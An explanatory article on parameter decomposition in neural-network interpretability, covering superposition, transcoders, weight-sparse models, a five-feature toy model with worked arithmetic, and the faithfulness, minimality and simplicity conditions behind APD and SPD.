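# Parameter decomposition of neural networks

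## Weights, activations and the search for a network's working parts

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. These methods write a trained network's weights, the numbers set by training, as a sum of learned pieces, and aim for the network to need only a few of those pieces for any one input. Researchers hope that each piece does one recognisable job. Most of the work so far comes from a small group at Apollo Research and later at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

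### What a network stores and what it computes

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. In the simplest kind of layer, a weight matrix (a rectangular grid of numbers) multiplies the list, so that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The layer then adds a constant, called the bias, to each sum and applies a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and a single position in the list after the nonlinear function is a neuron. A forward pass is one complete run from input to output. Language models do the same on a larger scale. Their input is text cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and their output is a probability for every possible next token.

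Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares studying activations alone to reading a program's runtime variables without opening its source code. Unlike source code, though, weights are not divided into lines and named functions. Written one after another, a network's weights form a single long vector, the parameter vector, which is a point in parameter space, a space with one dimension for each weight. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a small language model with 67 million parameters, and nothing in that model's parameter vector marks which weights do which job.

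### Directions read and directions written

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. A rank-one matrix is the simplest nonzero kind, and all its outputs lie along a single line. Every such matrix is an outer product uvᵀ of two vectors, so the entry in row i and column j is uᵢ times vⱼ. Multiplying it by an input x gives u(v·x), which is u scaled by the dot product v·x. This number measures how far x points along v. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, describe v as the direction the matrix reads and u as the direction it writes.

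If v = (1, −1) and u = (2, 0, 1), the matrix uvᵀ maps the input x = (3, 1) to (4, 0, 2), because v·x = 2. It maps (3, 3) to zero, because that input is orthogonal to v. Bushnaq and colleagues cite cases like this as one reason to think that a network uses only part of its weights on any given input, since the input has no component in the directions the other weights act on.

Singular value decomposition is the standard way to break a matrix into rank-one pieces. It writes W as σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where the read directions vᵢ are orthogonal to one another, as are the write directions uᵢ, and each σᵢ is the strength of its piece. The number of pieces equals the rank of W, which cannot exceed the matrix's smaller dimension. These constraints simplify the mathematics, but nothing in training forces a network's functions to use orthogonal directions or limits their number to the rank of a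 matrix. The procedure also doesn't account for what later layers do with the result.

### Removing a part and measuring the change

To find out whether part of a network matters, researchers ablate it. They remove it or scale it down, rerun the forward pass and compare the outputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. Suppose one vector in parameter space holds that fact, perhaps spread over many neurons in several layers. Setting the weights along that vector to zero should spoil the network's answers about the colour of the sky but make no difference on inputs that don't require the fact.

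The comparison needs a measure of how far apart two outputs are. For plain numbers the usual choice is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences. If the original output is (1, 0) and the ablated network gives (0.8, 0.1), the error is (0.04 + 0.01)/2 = 0.025. For probabilities the usual choice is the KL divergence, the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all possible outcomes, where p is the original probabilities and q the new ones. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. If the original network gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the ablated one gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) uses a version of the mean squared error for its small test networks and the KL divergence for real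 models that output probabilities.

### Why neurons, heads and layers make poor units

A network comes with some ready-made parts. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons. These parts would be easier to understand if each did only one thing.

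Neurons often don't correspond one-to-one with functions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes experiments by Gurnee and colleagues on compound words. In early layers, single neurons could distinguish a given compound from other word pairs that shared one of its tokens, but the same neurons also fired on unrelated phrases. Identifying one compound almost perfectly required summing the activations of three neurons. In middle layers, some neurons seemed to detect a single feature, such as French text. Yet ablating one such French neuron raised prediction loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, so a neuron that seems to detect a feature may contribute little to the model's predictions.

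Larger units have the same problem. Braun and colleagues cite evidence that some representations spread across several attention heads and others across layers. They grant that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network would be perfectly accurate, but it would be far too long, and its parts would each serve a mix of functions.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and the leading explanation for them is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case. Two features, each either on or off, share a single number h, with h = 1 when only the first is on and h = −1 when only the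 second is. The sign of h shows which one is on. The code fails only when both are on, because then h = 0, the same as when neither is. If each feature is on independently for one input in a hundred, both are on for one input in ten thousand. This is why superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that most features are off most of the time.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are stored at right angles in two neurons and then rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. This happens because the features no longer line up with individual neurons. The feature directions are still at right angles, and the layer holds no more features than it has dimensions.

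### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a layer holds more features than neurons, a sparse autoencoder can be used to try to recover them from the layer's activations. It turns an activation vector into a much longer vector that is mostly zeros, then rebuilds the original as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each nonzero entry. The full set of learned directions is called a dictionary. Training reduces the squared error of the rebuilt vector while penalising or capping the nonzero entries. A transcoder has the same structure but is trained to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes each transcoder feature as having an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature fires, and a decoder vector, which is scaled by that strength and added to the transcoder's output.

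Both methods have found many features that people can interpret. The best-documented complaint about them is feature splitting, in which a learned dictionary breaks one feature into increasingly narrow ones as the dictionary grows. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, which split into features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII in a larger dictionary. A punctuation feature may likewise split into separate ones for commas, full stops and question marks. According to a finding cited in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), only a third of the entries were new concepts after the dictionary doubled in size, and the rest represented existing concepts more sparsely.

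The network may still have a general punctuation feature, since the splits may come from the method's own training objective. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies. Using a small dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because the new entries in larger ones show that the small ones had missed some information altogether. Nobody knows whether there is a right dictionary size, or what it would be.

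Another complaint is that the rebuilt activations never quite equal the real ones, and the explanation doesn't cover the difference, called the reconstruction error. Analysts who trace a prediction through a transcoder include this error in their diagrams as unexplained nodes.

Bushnaq and colleagues mainly object that a transcoder has a different functional form from the MLP it imitates. It has its own weights and a much wider hidden layer, so an engineer cannot tell from a finding about a transcoder feature which of the model's weights to change. It is also hard to know whether the transcoder will still match the MLP on text unlike its training data. Chrisman and colleagues make the related point that activations in general show which features a network has extracted, but little about how it extracted them.

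These last complaints come from people who were building an alternative, and they overstate the contrast. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of the general formula for a parameter decomposition. The low opinion of neurons also needs some correction. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that, in later layers, about half of all feature activity came from features that closely matched a single neuron of the original model. They then replaced a layer with only its most active neurons plus a small learned correction. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original, measured by KL divergence, than transcoders did, even though the transcoders reproduced the layer's output with lower squared error. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to have no effect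 on the model's predictions.

Neurons did badly elsewhere in the same study. On a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature fired most strongly on the right phrase about three quarters of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. Neurons in early layers also had far fewer counterparts among the transcoder features. Neurons are probably a decent unit in some places and a poor one in others, so a better unit is still needed.

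### Five features in two dimensions

A very small network makes all this concrete, and it will serve as the example throughout. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced it to show that superposition really occurs. The network has to copy its input to its output through a bottleneck:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is a list of five features, each between 0 and 1 and usually 0. The matrix W has two rows and five columns, so h = Wx compresses the five numbers into two. The transpose Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, expands the two numbers back into five. Column i of W is the direction in the plane that represents feature i. Not counting the biases, the parameter vector has ten entries.

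Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so the network must either drop some features or let their directions overlap. When Elhage and colleagues trained it on inputs with many features on at once, it kept the two most important features, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was off 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, and their directions formed a regular pentagon, which minimizes the total squared overlap for five directions of equal length in a plane.

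The pentagon can be set up by hand. Put the five columns at steps of 72 degrees, each with length 1.203, and set every bias to −0.447:

W has first row (1.203, 0.372, −0.973, −0.973, 0.372)

and second row (0, 1.144, 0.707, −0.707, −1.144).

When only feature 1 is on, x = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying x by W gives the first column of W, so h = (1.203, 0). Multiplying h by Wᵀ then gives the dot product of h with each of the five columns. Each dot product is 1.203² = 1.447 times the cosine of the angle between that column and the first.

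| Feature | Angle from column 1 | Dot product with h | After adding the bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.447 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.447 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 3 | 144° | −1.171 | −1.618 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −1.171 | −1.618 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.447 | 0.000 | 0 |

The output is 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the others, to three decimal places. The nonzero dot products for features 2 to 5 are interference, caused by overlapping directions. ReLU alone removes the negative ones. The bias lowers the two positive ones, from the neighbours on either side, to zero, and lowers feature 1 from 1.447 to 1. The squared length plus the bias must therefore equal 1, and the squared length times cos 72° plus the bias must equal 0, which determines both the squared length and the bias.

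The result can be much worse when two features are on. Features 1 and 3 point well away from each other, so they largely cancel when both are on. Both of their outputs are 0, while the output for feature 2, which lies between them and is off, is 0.447. The mean squared error is 0.44. Such errors add little to the network's average loss only because these inputs are rare.

These hand-set values are exact only when a feature is fully on or fully off. At half strength, feature 1 comes out as 0.277 instead of 0.5. Training has to compromise across all the values in between. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) calculated that the pentagon settles at a length of 1.170 and a bias of −0.282 if one feature is on at a time. Half strength then gives 0.403, which is closer, but when a feature is at full strength, its neighbours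 come out as 0.141 instead of 0. The shape is the same in both cases, and the hand-set values are easier to follow because they are rounder.

Elhage and colleagues presented the network as a model of storage. A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the series in which their paper appeared, observes that it can equally be seen as five tiny circuits in superposition, each copying one feature from input to output. This second reading is the useful one for parameter decomposition because it implies that a method should find five parts, one for each feature. As Braun and colleagues note, singular value decomposition can't find these parts, since W has rank two and so yields at most two pieces. In the pentagon, those two pieces have equal strength, so any pair of perpendicular axes would do equally well, and neither axis need line up with a feature.

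Researchers have since published four methods for finding such parts. Braun and colleagues introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in January 2025. Chrisman and colleagues followed in April with Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D), which uses the gradients of an error with respect to the weights. In June, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the method of the same name (SPD), a successor to APD that is more stable and needs less compute. The work on the 67-million-parameter language model used the fourth method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), published in May 2026.

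## The single weight as a unit of explanation

The simplest unit for explaining a network is the raw weight, a single number in one of its matrices. The model consists of these weights, and its behaviour on any input follows from them. Obtaining them requires no second training procedure, so they cannot be artifacts of one. Anyone who knew what each weight was for would also know which number to change to edit the model.

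### Earlier attempts to read weights

The idea goes back to work on vision models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that weights connect features into circuits, small pieces of the network that people can study and understand. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program and were surprised that so few people looked at them. They examined the weights into a neuron that responds to cars and found that, roughly, it detects windows above wheels.

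A weight links two neurons, so its value means little until one knows what both neurons respond to. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) formalizes this problem by proving that inspecting any single weight matrix cannot distinguish between two transformers that compute different functions.

There are also far too many weights to read. Voss and colleagues generally looked at the largest ones and admitted that they did not know how much of the story lay in the long tail of small ones. Size can be a poor guide, though. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied virtual weights, which are products of a model's stored matrices that give the direct effect of one unit on another. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output favoured "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never followed "IN"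 in the training text. They put this down to superposition, which forces many connections through a narrow layer and creates some large ones by accident. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output raised the model's loss by only about 0.01. (The loss here is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.)

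Voss and colleagues saw some hope in sparse networks, which have few nonzero weights to read.

### Training a network with few weights

Four years later, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such networks at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Their models are small transformers that predict Python code. After each ordinary training update, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The share of nonzero weights starts at 100% and falls steadily over the first half of training, reaching about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

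To see whether this helped, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit in each model that could still do a given task, freezing everything else at its average activation. Across 20 simple tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quote, another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, and an attention head carries the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

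Small circuits can mislead, however. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on short stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing with "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. That circuit needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. Drori attributes this result to the search and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising.

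Gao and colleagues also estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, both to train and to run, as dense models of similar ability. For a given total size, a sparser model predicts text less well. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and has smaller circuits, but they could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists that limit and the extra computing power required. Other kinds of sparsity need less computing power. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) cut the attention connections between tokens to about 0.4% in models of up to 7 billion parameters without raising the loss, but the weights remain dense.

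To explain existing dense models, Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside the dense one, with learned maps between their activations. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type and mapped the change to the dense model, which then switched quotation marks. This method requires a second training run, which using raw weights as the unit of explanation was meant to avoid.

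### When one weight matters

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) count a single weight as understood if they can briefly describe the inputs on which ablating it changes the model's predictions. The description has to hold across the whole training distribution (the full range of text the model learned from), because a weight may do one thing in one task and something else in another.

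The automated test sets one weight at a time to zero, runs the model over a body of text and measures the KL divergence between the original and ablated predictions at every token. It then shows a language model the places that account for 90% of the total divergence, with eight tokens of context on either side. The language model writes 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that returns true or false at every position in a text.

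To score a description f, the test ablates the weight everywhere except where f is true, and then everywhere except where f is false. Call the resulting losses L(f) and L(not f). If L₀ is the loss of the intact model and L₁ the loss with the weight ablated everywhere, then

recovery = 1 − (L(f) − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L(not f) − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀)

Suppose ablating a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the description f is true lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where f is false lowers the loss to 2.009, the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which is 0.9 here, and the pass mark is 0.75. A description that is always true would score 1 but explain nothing, so the test rejects any description that holds at more than half of all positions. A description that picked half the positions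 at random would score about 0.5.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of two sparse and two dense models. The sparse models were a code model from Gao and colleagues, with about 99% of its weights at zero, and Drori's story model, with about 98%. The dense models were Pythia-70m, a general language model with 70 million parameters, and a story model with the same architecture as Drori's. The researchers wrote and chose descriptions of the weights using one slice of text, checked them on a second, and rescored them on ten more. They count a weight as robustly interpretable only if its average score over those ten slices is reliably high.

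| Model | Pass on the original slice | Pass on one new slice | Robust over ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code model (sparse) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Story model (sparse) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Story model (dense) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. These are the rates on one new slice. The robust rates are more reliable because a description can pass on a single slice by luck. In Pythia-70m, only 47% of the variation in scores between weights remained when the text changed, compared with 85 to 90% in the sparse models.

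Even the robust percentages depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Changing it moved the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, with stronger models producing higher rates, but the four models being explained always ranked in the same order. The gap between sparse and dense models is therefore much more reliable than any single percentage, and the two story models give the cleanest comparison. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that the "great majority" of parameters in their sparse models have an explanation, but this includes all the parameters that are zero, which need no explanation.

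One clear success is a weight in the code model that matters exactly when the current token is "import" or "from", with a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. Examining single weights can also give more detail than examining the neuron they feed. In the sparse story model, a neuron that seems to detect speech verbs has 86 nonzero input weights. Of the 20 with the strongest effects, six respond to verbs such as "said" and "whispered", three lower the neuron's activation on verbs of thinking such as "believed", and the rest respond mainly to punctuation or particular words. Not all 20 pass the test. For example, the one for "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 27%.

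Most weights fail the test, even in the sparse models. Some have effects too small to measure reliably, and others may have roles that the descriptions cannot express. Most descriptions test a single token, and none tracks anything over a long passage. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best description limited to the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark alone does not show whether it opens or closes a string. Including tokens up to eight positions back raised the score to 0.83. A better description language would therefore allow some of the failing weights to pass. But a passing description shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and nobody has checked whether the descriptions hold on text unlike the training data.

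Dense models do have a few very important single weights. Apple researchers found in *The Super Weight* that altering a handful of parameters can destroy a language model's ability to write coherent text. Weights like these would probably fail the test too, since a description that covers at most half the text can't explain damage that occurs everywhere.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim think their results on dense models support the motivation for learned parameter components, which may match recognisable functions where single weights do not. They consider a decomposition unnecessary in sparse models. They argue that working with the weights as trained avoids the question of whether learned components reflect the model or the objective used to find them. This advantage applies only to sparse models, which almost nobody uses.

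### Rotating the toy model

Superposition is one reason why single weights in dense models are hard to describe. Another is that a raw weight is a coordinate, and coordinates depend on the choice of axes. The five-feature toy model shows the problem exactly. It computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), and nothing happens to its two hidden numbers, h = Wx, before Wᵀ expands them again. Let R be the matrix that rotates the plane by 36 degrees, and replace W with RW. Because RᵀR is the identity matrix,

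(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW

and every output stays the same for every possible input. The weights, however, are now

first row (0.973, −0.372, −1.203, −0.372, 0.973)

second row (0.707, 1.144, 0, −1.144, −0.707).

The first column has changed from (1.203, 0) to (0.973, 0.707).

With one feature fully on at a time, the top-left weight matters for different inputs in the two networks. In the original network, setting it to zero makes the whole first column zero. The output for feature 1 then falls from 1 to 0 when that feature is on, and nothing changes when any other feature is on, so "feature 1 is on" perfectly describes when the weight matters. In the rotated network, setting the same weight to zero leaves the column at (0, 0.707). When feature 1 is on, its output falls to 0.053 and the output for feature 2 rises from 0 to 0.362. When feature 2 is on, the output for feature 1 rises from 0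 to 0.362. The right description is now "feature 1 or feature 2 is on", although the two networks behave identically when no weights are changed.

The weight below it was zero in the original network, so ablating it did nothing. In the rotated network it is 0.707, and ablating it halves the output for feature 1 and raises the output for feature 5 from 0 to 0.5. Neither weight has a meaning independent of the axes, but the whole column does, since ablating it removes feature 1 and leaves the other features unchanged in both networks.

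### What fixes the axes

This freedom to rotate disappears wherever the network treats each coordinate separately, as ReLU does. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.414, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Neurons therefore have fixed axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists the changes that leave the function of a simple ReLU transformer intact. One can reorder its neurons, or multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, but one cannot rotate the neurons.

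The list includes rotations of the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. For models with a common kind of normalisation, *ARO* (2026) gives the exact condition that the same rotation must apply to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, from the first layer to the last. Some models also scale each coordinate of the stream separately, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) counts this scaling among the things that fix the axes. McCann removes this obstacle by first absorbing the scaling factors into the neighbouring weights. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation to a trained model with 200 million parameters, and its loss barely changed from about 3.02.

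Training can still favour some axes. In the same model, extreme values kept appearing in particular coordinates of the stream. If the axes were arbitrary, these values should have been spread across many coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it rescales the update to each stored weight separately. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, found no favoured axes in models trained with a simpler algorithm that lacks this step. But favoured axes are not necessarily meaningful. McCann compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m and found that their residual streams differed by what looked like random rotations. After he undid the rotation, a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy worked almost as well on another. The copies seem to have learned much the same features and stored them along different axes.

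An MLP weight in a dense transformer therefore connects a neuron, whose axis is fixed, to a coordinate of the residual stream, whose axis is largely arbitrary. Sparse training fixes the residual stream axes too, because rotating them would generally fill in the zeros. Rotating the original toy model by 10 degrees, for example, leaves no zeros. Sparsity doesn't always narrow the choice to a single orientation, though. The pentagon has one zero whenever any of its five columns lies along any of the four half-axes, so a preference for zeros still leaves 20 possible orientations. A large matrix with 99% of its entries at zero should leave far less choice. In an ordinary dense network, a unit of explanation has to keep its meaning when the axes are rotated, as the whole column does in the toy model.

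## What a parameter component is and what it must satisfy

When the axes of the toy model rotated, the individual weights in a column of W changed roles, but the column as a whole kept its role. Parameter decomposition extends this idea from columns to pieces of any shape. A parameter component is a vector in parameter space, with one entry for every weight in the target model. Most of its entries may be zero, and the others may lie in any neurons, attention heads or layers. An entry can exceed the weight it contributes to, or have the opposite sign, as long as other components offset the difference.

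Braun and colleagues look for mechanisms in parameter space because training stores everything a network learns in a single parameter vector. That vector implements the target model's whole computation, and the zero vector implements none of it. A vector that implements one part of the computation should therefore lie between the two, by which they mean that it is shorter than the full vector and points in a broadly similar direction.

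### The three conditions

There are endless ways to write one vector as a sum of others, and most of them reveal nothing. Braun and colleagues therefore set three conditions. Write θ* for the target model's parameter vector and P₁, …, P_C for the C components. Parameter faithfulness requires that

θ* = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

In practice, training satisfies this condition only approximately, by reducing the squared difference between the two sides. The condition is stricter than matching behaviour. The rotated toy model has the same outputs as the original on every input, but components that sum to its weights do not sum to the original's weights.

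Minimality applies to one input at a time. For an input x, let s_c(x) be 1 if component c stays in the network and 0 if it is ablated. The network then runs with the weights

κ(x) = s₁(x)P₁ + s₂(x)P₂ + … + s_C(x)P_C

and its output has to stay close to the target model's output on x. Minimality means achieving this with as few 1s as possible, and the choice of components can change with every input.

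Simplicity limits how much machinery each component contains, measured by rank. If P_c,l is the part of component c that lies in weight matrix l, the quantity to minimise is

Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l rank(P_c,l)

A component that reads one direction and writes one direction in a single matrix has a total rank of 1, and one with two such pairs in each of three matrices has a total rank of 6. Because a little noise gives almost any matrix full rank, practical methods replace rank with smoother measures.

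Dropping any one condition allows a useless decomposition. The whole parameter vector, taken as a single component, sums to the weights and is the only component any input needs, but it is as complicated as the network itself. Individual weights, taken as separate components, also sum to the full vector, and each has rank one, but most inputs would need an enormous number of them. Small networks trained separately to imitate the target model on different tasks could be simple, with only a few needed per input, but still be unrelated to the target model's weights.

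The conditions also conflict with one another, so in the SPD paper Bushnaq and colleagues give each a weight and minimise the total. Recent papers, including *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), list a fourth condition, now called mechanistic faithfulness, which requires that the unneeded components can be ablated in any combination. Braun and colleagues had already stated this requirement in an appendix.

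### Splitting the toy model by columns

The five-feature toy model has an obvious candidate decomposition. Let Z₁ be W with every column except the first set to zero, let Z₂ keep only the second column, and so on:

Z₁ has first row (1.203, 0, 0, 0, 0) and second row (0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

Z₂ has first row (0, 0.372, 0, 0, 0) and second row (0, 1.144, 0, 0, 0).

Each column of W appears in exactly one of the five matrices, so the matrices sum to W. Each matrix Z_c has rank one because it is the outer product of column c and a vector with a 1 in position c and zeros elsewhere. Applied to an input, Z_c multiplies feature c's direction in the plane by the feature's strength.

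When only feature 1 is on and Z₁ replaces W, the hidden vector is h = (1.203, 0), as before. Multiplying it by Z₁ᵀ gives 1.447 for feature 1 and exactly 0 for the other four. Adding the bias of −0.447 changes these to 1.000 and −0.447, and ReLU returns (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The full network produces the same output, but only after the bias and ReLU remove its interference. The outputs match for each feature alone, at every strength from 0 to 1.

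An input with two features on can need more than two components. When features 1 and 2 are on, Z₁ + Z₂ reproduces the network's output. But when features 1 and 3 are on, the full network returns 0.447 for feature 2, which is off, while Z₁ + Z₃ returns 0. The decomposition must account for what the network does, including its mistakes, so this input also needs Z₂, which restores the error exactly.

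Singular value decomposition cannot produce this split because it gives at most two pieces here. One valid choice for the pentagon is to put the first row of W in one piece and the second row in the other. The first piece is then enough for feature 1, but every other feature needs both. With only the second piece, turning on feature 2 gives 0.862 for feature 2 and 0.362 for feature 3. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which Voss and colleagues used on vision models, builds a matrix from parts that have no negative entries, so it cannot reproduce W, which has some. Braun and colleagues point out that it is also limited to two parts here.

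The column split avoids this limit because its components do not need orthogonal write directions. The five write directions lie in a plane, so they cannot all be orthogonal, but the five components are orthogonal in the ten-dimensional parameter space. Braun and colleagues think that even a network with superposition cannot have more mechanisms than weights.

### The shortest description

Braun and colleagues derive both minimality and simplicity from the minimum description length principle, the idea that the best explanation of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. They apply this principle to descriptions of the machinery a network uses on one input.

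Suppose a network has 1,000 rank-one components, and recording how strongly each one affected the output takes α = 8 bits. A complete list takes 8,000 bits. If only ten components had any effect, a list of just those ten is shorter. Each entry needs log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, to identify the component and 8 bits to record its strength, so the list takes about 180 bits.

Two rank-one pieces that always act together can share an index, so describing them as one rank-two component takes 26 bits instead of 36. Allowing such mergers gives the general formula

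L(x) = Σ_c s_c(x) [log₂ C + α Σ_l rank(P_c,l)]

The log₂ C term penalizes each component in use, which encourages minimality, and the α term penalizes their total rank, which encourages simplicity. A separate penalty for parameter faithfulness ties the description to the network's actual weights.

Merging lengthens the description for an input that needs only one of the two pieces, because it adds α bits for the other. If n inputs use both pieces and m inputs use only one, merging shortens the total when, roughly, n log₂ C is greater than mα. With the numbers above, n has to be at least 0.8 times m. If α is zero, everything merges back into the target model, and if α is very large, every component has rank one.

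For the toy model, the formula gives the following averages over the five inputs with one feature fully on, again with α = 8.

| How W is split | Components | Used per input | Rank used per input | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16.0 |
| Singular value decomposition, by rows | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 16.2 |
| Nonzero raw weights | 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 20.1 |
| Columns | 5 | 1 | 1 | 10.3 |

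The columns give the shortest description for any α above log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Below that, the shortest description leaves W whole. In the interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan told Sharkey, one of APD's developers, that he had expected the principle to determine such settings by itself. Sharkey replied that one has to fix some quantities, such as the acceptable error, before minimising the others, and hoped at best for a range of good trade-offs. The principle therefore combines the conditions into one goal but does not determine how finely to divide the network.

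Filan also asked why the method counts components per input and not in total. If one input uses components 1, 3 and 5 and another uses 2, 4 and 6, each input uses only three, but there are six to understand. Sharkey agreed that it is better for inputs to share components and expected training to favour this. The formula itself encourages sharing only weakly, because the total number of components, C, enters as log₂ C. Doubling C adds only one bit for each component in use.

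### From short descriptions to mechanisms

Braun and colleagues argue that components that meet the conditions should be called the network's mechanisms, and the SPD paper adopts this as a definition. The argument depends on three premises, each open to dispute.

One premise of parameter decomposition is that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input. Some weights read directions that are absent from the input, and some feed neurons that ReLU has set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues assume this in their work on a language model, because a network that used every mechanism on every input would have no separable parts to find. That explains why the method needs the premise, but it doesn't show that real networks satisfy it. They acknowledge in a footnote that one must first accept that mechanisms exist at all outside toy models.

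Filan asked Sharkey whether the method uncovers parts that are really there or just finds the nicest way to divide up a network. Sharkey was undecided. He said that even when someone designs a network by hand, the designer's account is better than an equivalent one only because it uses fewer or simpler parts. On this view, the shortest description is worth having whether or not there is a true one. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it requires giving up the stronger claim that the components are the parts the network was built from.

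The argument also assumes that mechanisms are vectors that add up to the weights. One objection is that adding the mechanisms' weights does not add their outputs. In the toy model with features 1 and 3 on, Z₁ alone returns 1 for feature 1, and Z₃ alone returns 1 for feature 3. Their outputs sum to (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), but the full network returns (0, 0.447, 0, 0, 0).

The definition adds the weights of the needed components, not their outputs, and then runs the network once with all its nonlinearities. Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₃ reproduces the 0.447 exactly, although none of the three produces it alone. The definition still assumes what Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity, which means that mechanisms combine by addition in parameter space and that ablating the idle ones leaves the output roughly unchanged. Theoretical designs for networks that compute more functions than they have neurons satisfy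 this assumption, up to an error about as large as the noise from superposition. Whether trained language models also satisfy it is an empirical question.

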